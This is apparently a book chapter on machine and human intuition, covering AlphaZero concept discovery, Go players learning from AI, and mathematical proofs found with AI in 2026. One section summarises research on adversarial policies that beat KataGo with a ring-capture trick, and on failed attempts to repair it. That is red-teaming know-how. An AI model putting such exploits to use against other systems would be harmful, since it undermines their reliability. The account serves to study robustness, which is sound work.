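Probes can find only concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that it corresponds to a direction in the network's internal numbers, which is a list of weights like those in a probe. Nobody could label examples of an unknown concept, so they used AlphaZero's own search to supply the examples.

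The researchers started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, because the difference between them is probably something the program learned late. For each position, they compared the line of play that the search chose with lines it rejected. They then looked for a list of weights that gave every position in the chosen line a higher score than the matching position in the rejected ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer has three numbers, 2, 5 and 1 for the chosen position and 2, 1 and 3 for the rejected one, and that the scores must differ by at least 1. The weights 0, 0.25 and 0 achieve this, giving scores of 1.25 and 0.25, and so do the weights 0, 0 and −0.5. The method picks the first set because the sizes of its weights add up to less. This preference makes the list sparse, meaning that most of its weights are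 zero. The real lists are much longer, since one of the layers they used has 16,384 numbers. The problem is convex, so a standard algorithm can find the best list without getting stuck on one that is only better than similar lists.

Most lists found this way were useless or familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They first tested whether another program could learn each concept. They used an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. It learned faster from positions illustrating the concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples improved it as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play would have. Only 2.4 per cent of the concepts passed this test.

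Next they removed concepts that might already be present in human play. They compared how well they could rebuild each list from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games, and kept only the concepts that could be rebuilt better from AlphaZero's. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. The comparison is a reasonable but partial test of novelty, since grandmasters might know an idea but rarely get a chance to use it in their games.

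Finally, the researchers tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster worked on puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

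| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. In one puzzle that a grandmaster missed, he moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's position just enough for White to give up its queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later. Players know about provoking a weakness and about sacrificing a queen, but hardly anyone would combine the two like this for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before and two of four after.

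With four players and about four puzzles per concept in each round, chance could explain much of the gain. The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but results that vary this much between concepts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be larger than chance usually produces, but by a smaller margin.

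The study also lacked a control group of grandmasters who studied other strong AlphaZero moves. The players may have learned only that these puzzles had surprising answers, and so looked for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely because grandmasters look for unusual ideas all the time. They call the result a proof of concept and say it is unclear exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common. So if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them from examples without a definition, as the students learned the dot patterns.

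Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, suggest that a version of AlphaZero built on a language model could teach players better through conversation. It could name a new concept, set puzzles just beyond what the player can solve and answer her questions. They did not build such a teacher. It would also have to show that its explanations matched what made it choose its moves.

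### How professional Go players changed

After he lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017, Ke Jie, then the top-ranked Go player, said that computers "tell us that humans are completely wrong". Players began to imitate moves that their teachers had discouraged. For example, they had learned not to invade a corner early, because this gave the opponent a strong wall of stones facing the centre. AlphaGo often invaded early, and professionals soon did too, having decided that the wall was worth less than they had thought.

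*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) used a superhuman Go program to assess more than 5.8 million moves played by professionals between 1950 and 2021. After such programs appeared, professionals made significantly better moves and played more moves that nobody had tried before. This method counts copying the program as improvement by definition, but that is less of a problem because the program's evaluations are the best available. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating was 5,185 and no person has passed 3,900, a gap at which a person would expect to win fewer than one game in a thousand.

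The timing suggests that players needed to study the programs, not just watch them win. *Computers and chess masters* describes research by Choi and colleagues in which move quality stayed fairly steady until a free program became available in early 2017. It then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained much more than older ones. In a related study, Korean players doing military service without access to such a program did not improve significantly, while their peers did. Players in both groups could read about AlphaGo's games, so this is good evidence that the programs caused the change.

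It is harder to tell whether players understood more or had only memorised better openings. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the board players leave unsettled at once, which is hard to memorise. They used a Go program called KataGo to estimate who would end up owning each point, added random stones, and measured which groups and disputed areas changed together. From this they calculated what they call strategic tension, which is high when many areas depend on one another. Tension was higher in professional games after 2016 than before. Weaker players have even higher tension, because they get into many local fights, so the rise is not what one would expect if professionals had simply become stronger in the old way.

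However, tension started to rise around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory. Cerioli and colleagues note that early programs with Monte Carlo tree search appeared around then, but those programs were much weaker than professionals, who had little reason to imitate them. Something else probably started the trend, and AlphaGo and its successors then seem to have sped it up.

### Beating a superhuman program with a ring

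Some people who tried the ARC puzzles found a rule that fitted every example but gave the wrong answer. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, had a similar fault. The researchers trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and used that copy's network to predict KataGo's replies when searching for moves.

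Against the first opponent, KataGo ended the game too early, which a simple added rule prevented. The second opponent led KataGo to build a large group in the shape of a ring, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. With 4,096 visits of search per move, which makes it much stronger than any person, KataGo lost 97.3 per cent of the games. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72 per cent. This opponent was so bad at ordinary Go that it lost to amateurs.

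Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, studied these games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his online games against a leading KataGo program. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat anyone.

Search didn't correct KataGo's error because each line it examined ended with the network's estimate of the position, and the network rated the ring as safe. Only a line that ran to the capture would have corrected the estimate. For the same reason, KataGo could not easily have corrected the error through self-play. Players learn that a group lives or dies by its liberties and by whether it can make space the opponent cannot fill, and they can check this for a group of any shape. KataGo's network had learned something that agreed with this rule for almost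 every group that came up in self-play.

Language models that play Go can have a simpler form of the same fault. A move puts a group in *atari* if it leaves the group with exactly one liberty. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested a model on pairs of positions that differed by a local change, so that a move gave atari in one but not the other. The model was right about both positions in only 14.6 per cent of pairs, and in 58.1 per cent it classified the move as atari in both. It seems to have learned what atari usually looks like without counting the liberties.

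From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original opponent then hardly ever won, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program, it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of repair by training a new opponent against each. The first was further training on ring positions, which later versions of KataGo had already received. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against it. The third was a new program built with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, in case the fault came from the way KataGo's network combines neighbouring points.

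| Repair | Games won by the new opponent | Visits per move for the repaired program |
|---|---|---|
| More training on ring positions | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

Most of the successful attacks again used rings, of different sizes and with different stones inside. People handle these variations easily, but each repaired network learned to defend only against the kinds of ring it had trained on, not the next kind. This fits the Dreyfus brothers' 1988 concern that a network might learn something different from its examples than a person would. The repairs helped somewhat. After the nine rounds, one new opponent won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits.

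Because the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that trains only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, so its training games are unlikely to include positions that expose it. AlphaZero's training gives the prompt and accurate feedback that Kahneman and Klein required for skilled intuition, but only on the kinds of position that two copies of the same player produce. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a wide variety of opponents, or letting a program keep learning while others attack it.

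## Mathematical intuition, from Poincaré to the machine-found proofs of 2026

KataGo's network rated its ring of stones as safe until an opponent captured it. Mathematicians also have confident hunches that turn out to be wrong, but they can check them with proofs, which cover every case, including those nobody has thought of. If proof can supply certainty, it isn't obvious what mathematicians still need intuition for.

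### Seeing the end from afar

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré thought mathematicians needed intuition both to find proofs and to understand them. *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics* (Poincaré, 1905) contrasts mathematicians who advance one careful step at a time with those who reach results quickly, though the results may not hold up. His example of the careful kind is Charles Méray, who took several pages to prove that an angle can always be divided into equal parts, which nobody doubts. Felix Klein worked more intuitively. To find out whether a certain kind of function exists on an abstract surface, he imagined the surface as a sheet of metal and connected two of its points to a battery. A current must flow, and the way it spreads out gives the function. Klein knew this was only a sketch of a proof.

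A strict logician would check a proof by cutting it into tiny steps and confirming each one. Poincaré compared this to watching chess while knowing only how the pieces move. The spectator can tell that every move is legal, but not why the player chose it. The player needs to know why even more, because he has many legal moves and few of them help him win. Poincaré called intuition the faculty that "makes us see the end from afar". In his view, we use logic to prove things, and intuition to discover them and to see how the parts of a proof make a whole.

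Poincaré knew that the word "intuition" covered several abilities, including picturing things, generalising from examples, and grasping the whole numbers. The last of these convinces us that if a rule holds for 1, and always passes from one number to the next, it holds for all of them. It was the only one of the three he trusted completely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Poincaré's Philosophy of Mathematics* calls his position Kantian, since he thought all of mathematics rests on intuition.

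In 1939 the English mathematician Alan Turing divided mathematical reasoning into intuition and ingenuity. Intuition is making "spontaneous judgments which are not the result of conscious trains of reasoning". Ingenuity is arranging the problem so that nobody could seriously doubt the judgments that remain. To add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, for example, you need the ingenuity to pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on. Anyone can then see that there are 50 pairs, each worth 101, which makes 5,050.

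The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a fixed list of rules can't replace intuition, as some logicians had hoped, because any consistent system of rules that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Turing studied what happens when one repeatedly adds such statements as new axioms, and found that somebody still has to judge which additions are legitimate. Within one fixed system, though, a machine could list the provable statements until the desired theorem turned up, and so, Turing wrote, "ingenuity is replaced by patience". He added in a footnote that he was ignoring the faculty that tells interesting topics from dull ones, and was treating mathematicians as if their only job were to decide which statements are true.

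### A curve with no tangent

If you zoom in on a smooth curve, it looks more and more like a straight line, the tangent. Sharp corners have no tangent, but most mathematicians of the early nineteenth century assumed that an unbroken curve could have only scattered corners. In 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented an unbroken curve that has no tangent anywhere. It is a sum of infinitely many waves:

height at x = cos(πx) + a cos(bπx) + a² cos(b²πx) + a³ cos(b³πx) + …

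Here a lies between 0 and 1, b is an odd whole number, and a × b is greater than 1 + 3π/2, or about 5.71. If a is ½ and b is 13, each wave is half as high as the one before and 13 times as frequent, so it is 6.5 times as steep. The heights 1, ½, ¼ and so on never add up to more than 2, so the curve has a definite height at every point and no gaps. But the waves' steepest slopes keep growing, from about 3 to 20, 133, 863 and so on. Weierstrass's condition on a and b makes each new wave steep enough to outweigh all the earlier ones together, so the slope never settles on a single value, however far you zoom in.

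Poincaré explained why intuition gets this wrong. We can't picture a curve without giving it some width, and the width hides the finest detail. If you draw this curve at ten centimetres to the unit, the waves after the first ten together move it by at most a fifth of a millimetre, less than the width of a pencil line.

In 1933 the Austrian mathematician Hans Hahn collected this and other failures in a lecture on the crisis in intuition. He concluded that Kant was wrong to treat intuition as a pure source of knowledge that comes before experience. Hahn called intuition "force of habit rooted in psychological inertia". But habits can change, and he expected people to find unfamiliar geometries intuitive if they used them for long enough.

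Mathematicians' intuition about rough curves also changed. In 1931 Stefan Banach proved that, in a precise sense, most unbroken curves have no tangent anywhere. Mathematicians also found that the standard model of a particle jostled in a liquid almost always produces such a curve. People who work with these curves no longer find them shocking, and may picture a coastline that shows new bays at every magnification.

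*Mature Intuition and Mathematical Understanding*, by D'Alessandro and Stevens, calls the result of this sort of training "mature intuition", the ability to draw fast, fluent, reliable and insightful conclusions about a subject. A child's sense that multiplying makes numbers bigger is fast and fluent but unreliable, since it fails when she multiplies by a half. D'Alessandro and Stevens cite the mathematician Terence Tao's three stages of mathematical education, in which students begin with examples and vague ideas, then learn strict proof, and finally return to their early intuitions and refine them using what they have proved. Intuition in the third stage is still habit in Hahn's sense, but the habit comes from better experience.

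### What counts as a polyhedron

A counterexample may also show that people had never decided what a word meant. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that V − E + F = 2 for a solid with flat faces, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. The Hungarian-born philosopher Imre Lakatos told what happened next in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) as an argument among imaginary students, with the real order of events in the footnotes.

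The class starts from a proof by Augustin-Louis Cauchy. Imagine the solid is hollow and has a rubber surface. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. With one face gone, V − E + F should be 1. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. Then remove triangles one by one from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle has three corners, three edges and one face, so the total is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

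The proof looks convincing, but some solids break the formula.

| Solid | Corners | Edges | Faces | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubic hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Small cube standing in the middle of a larger one | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |

Simon Lhuilier noticed the hollow cube in about 1812 and Johann Hessel rediscovered it twenty years later, both after seeing one crystal enclosed in another. Cauchy's proof fails at a particular step for each exception. The frame's surface won't stretch flat after a face is removed, and the hollow cube has a second surface inside that the stretching doesn't reach. When a small cube sits on a larger one, the top of the larger cube is a ring around the smaller one. The first diagonal across that ring adds an edge but doesn't divide the face, so V − E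 + F drops by one.

One response was to say that a hollow cube isn't a polyhedron but two polyhedra, one inside the other. Lakatos called this "monster-barring". It saves Euler's formula, but any awkward case can be excluded in the same way. A more cautious response was to limit the formula to solids without dents. That is safe but excludes too much, because the formula also holds for an L-shaped block. Lakatos preferred to go back to the proof, find the step that failed and make it a condition. The formula then holds for any solid whose surface stretches flat once you remove a face, provided that every diagonal cuts its face in two. Nobody had that concept until people went looking for it because of the counterexamples.

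Poincaré later treated V − E + F as a measurement of a surface rather than a law that some solids break. For a surface in one piece, with faces like those Cauchy's proof needs, the number is 2 minus twice the number of tunnels through it. This approach accounts for two exceptions to Euler's rule. A frame has one tunnel, so its number is 0. The hollow cube has two separate surfaces, each with a value of 2, so its number is 4.

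Philosophers also had to decide whether to give up a definition, that of knowledge, when Gettier described Smith and his coins. The geometers had an advantage because they could compare definitions by the theorems each made possible.

### Brouwer and Gödel

In these cases proof corrected intuition, but the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer thought that intuition was the mathematics and a written proof was only a record of it. From 1907 he argued that mathematics consists of constructions in the mind, which begin with our experience of one moment giving way to the next. From this we get one, then two, and by repetition all the whole numbers. For Brouwer, a statement is true only when someone has carried out the construction that makes it true, so he refused to assume that every statement about an infinite collection must be either true or false. For example, nobody knows whether the decimals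 of pi contain a million sevens in a row. Most mathematicians think they either do or don't, but Brouwer held that we can't say even this until someone finds such a run or shows that there can't be one. Weierstrass's curve didn't count against his view, since he did not mean pictures by "intuition". But few mathematicians followed him, because they would have had to give up many standard theorems.

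Gödel thought that mathematical intuition was something like perception, and that sets exist whether or not anyone thinks about them. In 1964 he wrote that the axioms of set theory "force themselves upon us as being true". He was discussing the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinity is both larger than that of the whole numbers and smaller than that of the points on a line. By then Gödel and Paul Cohen had shown that the usual axioms can't settle it. Gödel expected intuition to lead people to new axioms that could, especially if they also judged possible axioms by what followed from them. He thought the paradoxes about sets were no more damaging to mathematics than optical illusions are to physics. In 1973 Paul Benacerraf raised a problem for this kind of view. We see a cup because light travels from it to our eyes, but nothing comparable travels from a set, so it is hard to explain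 how we could perceive one.

### A network that pointed to a pattern

Mathematicians use intuition to decide which statements are worth trying to prove. In 2021 a neural network helped them do this in knot theory. A mathematical knot is a closed loop of string, and an invariant is a quantity that doesn't change however you bend the loop. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, a whole number that topologists can calculate from a surface with the knot as its edge. Others are geometric. For a large class of knots, called hyperbolic, the space around the knot has only one possible curved geometry of a certain kind, so any length or volume in it is an invariant.

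*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* describes how researchers from DeepMind and university topologists hypothesized that the two kinds of invariant were related in some undiscovered way. To test this, they trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. If it could do this for knots it had not been trained on, there had to be a relation.

The network could predict the signature, but that didn't show what the relation was. According to *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022), the researchers then used gradient methods to score each of a dozen inputs by how much it affected the prediction, which amounts to nudging an input and seeing how far the output moves. Three inputs stood out. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that all three describe the surface of a thin tube around the knot, and that training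 a second network on these three alone confirmed that they held nearly all the information about the signature.

The surface of the tube is a parallelogram with its opposite sides joined. One side, μ, goes once around the tube, and the other, λ, goes once along the knot. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, describe what they did next. They plotted the signature against one of the measurements, coloured the points by another, and saw a curved pattern. This led them to define a new quantity, the natural slope:

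natural slope = real part of λ ÷ μ

If you start at a point on a loop around the tube and walk at right angles to the loop, along the knot, until you get back to it, you usually arrive further round than you started. The natural slope counts how many times round you have gone, and it turned out to be close to twice the signature. For one knot with 12 crossings, the slope is −18.6 and the signature is −8, which doubles to −16. For the stevedore knot, the slope is 1.8 and the signature is 0.

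Their first conjecture was that the gap between the two is never more than a constant times the volume of the space around the knot, plus another constant. It held up on large collections of knots, but it is false. By twisting three strands of a knot more and more, Davies and colleagues made the gap outgrow any such limit. They then proved a weaker statement:

|2 × signature − slope| < constant × volume ÷ (injectivity radius)³

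The injectivity radius measures how tight the space is at its tightest point, and heavy twisting creates tight places. Mathematicians revised this conjecture much as they had revised Euler's formula. A pattern in familiar examples suggested a rule, someone constructed an unfamiliar example that violated it, and the revised rule included a concept that the first one lacked.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis thinks people overstated the network's part. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), he argues that ordinary statistics would probably have been enough for the knot result. This is plausible, since there are only 220 ways to choose three inputs from a dozen. He also objects to "guides human intuition", because the network mainly marked many possible conjectures as false and a few as worth studying. *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) is more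 favorable, and suggests that networks are most useful for the intuitive parts of the work, such as spotting patterns and guessing where counterexamples might be.

These descriptions are closer than they seem, because much of a mathematician's intuition consists of picking out the conjectures worth studying. But the network did only a small part of the work. It detected a relation without stating what it was, much as a person can sense that three words are connected but be unable to name the link. People had the idea of looking, defined the slope, found the counterexample and wrote the proof. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that others have since used the same method in a different field, the study of spaces called affine Deligne–Lusztig varieties.

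### A counterexample that looked like a miracle

By 2026 machines were finding the mathematics themselves. When a long string is wrapped several times around a drum, points close together on the string touch the drum in different places, but points exactly one turn apart touch it in the same place. The wrapping is therefore reversible locally but not as a whole. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, was that this can't happen with polynomial maps over the complex numbers, so any such map that is locally reversible everywhere is also reversible as a whole. Such a map is locally reversible everywhere exactly when a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant.

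In July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the conjecture is false in three dimensions and above. The map takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns three. If u stands for 1 + xy, they are:

- u³z + y²u(1 + 3u)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(1 + 3u)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −¼), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−¼, 0, 0). A reader can check this by hand. At the first point, u is 1 and most of the terms vanish.

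Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, explains why this looks like "a massive miracle". The determinant of a map of this degree could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and all of them must be zero. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has at most 120 coefficients, so a map made of three has at most 360 to choose. Tao thought brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map. Something must have narrowed the search to a few promising forms, though the formula doesn't show what it was.

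Mathematicians soon explained the example in geometric terms. Tao wrote his own account for practice, relying on as few coincidences as he could, though some remarkable ones remained. He replaced ordinary three-dimensional space with an equivalent shape inside five-dimensional space, where it is easier to see how a map could be reversible locally but not as a whole. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

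### The Riemann hypothesis

The counterexample fits in a few lines, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared four months later was far too long for anyone to read. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a claim about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard smooth estimate is off by only 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the error up to any number x is never much larger than the square root of x.

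On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same sort of claim about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. He published it only in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

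Lean's users spent the next day checking it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the formal statement matches the hypothesis, the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accept the proof. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of these is a form of the axiom of choice, which implies that every statement is either true or false, so Brouwer would not have accepted the proof as it stands. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed that version too.

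Alpöge has described who led at each stage. As a student he had secretly planned to tackle the hypothesis decades later, and he tried to learn every tool he might need. In early October 2026 he and Claude were combining two very different ideas in a simplified setting. He saw which real situation resembled the simplified one and steered the work towards it. Claude then took the lead, making dozens of suggestions that astonished him. He wrote that near the end "Claude far outpaced me".

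One of those suggestions concerned a method that Sergei Stepanov invented around 1970 for a related problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov built a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for ten of them, there are at most ten solutions. Repeated zeros are detected by differentiating, and whole numbers can't be differentiated, so the method had no obvious counterpart for primes. Claude proposed getting the same effect from a long chain of operations called theta lifts, each turning one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have √X links.

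Poincaré said that analogy guides even the most logical mathematicians, who have to notice how a new problem resembles an old one and then how it differs. By this account, Alpöge noticed the resemblance and Claude worked out how to handle the difference. The account comes from one participant, an employee of the company that makes Claude, who wrote it within days of finishing. He says he isn't an expert on some of the later parts and had to paraphrase a summary of them. He has little reason to play down his own share, though.

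### Whether the machine had an intuition

Turing's patient machine could not have found this proof. If each line of the 76,000-line version had offered just two possibilities, the number of combinations would have nearly 23,000 digits. Finding the proof required a way to pick out promising steps, the job Poincaré gave to intuition. In a language model, the network does this by making some continuations more probable than others, much as AlphaZero's policy directs its search to some moves first. In that limited sense, a machine now has mathematical intuition of a high order, and its choices led to a proof that passed a check allowing no errors. Nobody can yet say why the network favoured √X links.

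The experience behind the machine-found proofs differs from a mathematician's. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says that on a first look the proof seems to use the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and on the Langlands program, a web of conjectures that links number theory to the study of symmetry. Few people know all of this well, and Alpöge says that he doesn't. A model has trained on nearly all the published literature, so part of its advantage may be that it can find resemblances between fields that no single person has studied together.

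It is harder to say whether Claude understands the proof. It applied a method to a new kind of case and helped to rewrite the result far more briefly, and both count in its favour. The evidence that it can explain the proof is weaker. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, which is why Alpöge released only the code. The mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, had made a similar complaint about the models he used. He says that their paragraphs look reasonable one at a time but the whole goes nowhere, with several paragraphs on elementary details and the key point hidden in a passing phrase. If a person wrote like that, we would doubt that she knew which step mattered.

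### What a proof is for

The Lean check confirms that every step of the proof is valid, just as Poincaré's chess spectator confirms that every move is legal. Many mathematicians have therefore said that the Riemann hypothesis is proved but not yet understood, and they disagree about how much that matters.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026), a mathematician who left research to found a company, starts from William Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. He distinguishes official mathematics, which derives theorems from axioms, from the secret mathematics in mathematicians' heads. The theorem he considers his second best was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and inventing definitions that made it simple to express. Others have since used those definitions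 in a 700-page book. But the profession gives its best jobs to those who prove the hardest theorems, and gives little credit for definitions or explanations. G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that explaining was "work for second-rate minds". Bessis fears that if machines take over proving theorems, the public will conclude that mathematicians have nothing left to do.

In September, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. The answer is yes. In *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) say that this is an answer but not yet a solution. A logical proof can be checked by a mechanical procedure, while an intelligible proof lets people see why the result is true, connect it with other ideas and use it. In the past, a proof was nearly always both, because nobody could write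 a very complicated proof without having the ideas behind it. They quote the institute that offers the prize for the problem, which says that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

Tao (2026) had made a related point five days before OpenAI's announcement. He wrote that an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem would hardly change weather forecasting, so its main value lay in the new mathematics people would develop while working on it. He worried that an AI solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

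Idrissi mostly agrees with Bessis, but he thinks that knowing a statement is true has a value of its own, sometimes an enormous one. For example, mathematicians had proved many theorems that assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis. One of them concerns a quick test for whether a number n is prime, which tries whole numbers in turn, looking for one that shows n is not prime. If the hypothesis holds, it is enough to try those up to 2(ln n)², or about 106,000 for a number of a hundred digits. That guarantee is now unconditional, and nobody has to understand the proof to rely on it. So it seems too strong to say that the problem isn't solved. Idrissi's own description, that the result is known but the work isn't done, is better.

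Intelligible arguments can also go wrong. De Toffoli and Duede recall Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn's 1993 complaint about one of Thurston's theorems. His insight was real, but he had published too little of the proof, and the gap became a roadblock for others. On the day that Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Feeling that one understands such a proof does not guarantee that it is correct, any more than an "aha" does.

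A readable text accompanying a checked proof may not explain that proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof settles the question, but anyone who reads the manuscript to learn why the result is true may learn a different argument.

### Digesting a proof

Tao calls the work of turning a correct proof into one that people grasp "digestion", and he ranked three results announced on 20 November by how far their digestion had progressed. The most digested was a proof that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can produce infinite speeds with no outside force. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written it, with heavy use of AI, in a form that people can read. Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof of the same for the Navier–Stokes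 equations ranked second, because its strategy is clear but it still needs a proper write-up. The Riemann proof was the least digested. Tao expected its digestion to take some time, though he noted that people at least have a human author to ask.

Mathematicians had already had some practice at interpreting machine-found results. According to Anthropic, Claude had earlier failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a new partial result, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then studied how the result related to what people already knew. In *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*, Tao (2026) tried to do for a problem about shifted waves what he had done for the Jacobian conjecture. In October he also suggested using AI to increase understanding rather than replace it. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invited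 people to explore the recent arguments against Siegel zeros, a possible kind of exception to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, through an older and more concrete problem.

Work on understanding the Riemann proof began within a day. Sernau's team posted their short version in two editions, a compact one of 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000, so shortening a proof evidently doesn't always make it clearer. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, used three AI systems to help him write a guide in the language of classical number theory, which grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 a day later. The guide shows how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality about sums over powers of primes, and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements. It proves none of the thirteen outright, so readers still have to trust the code for the inequality itself.
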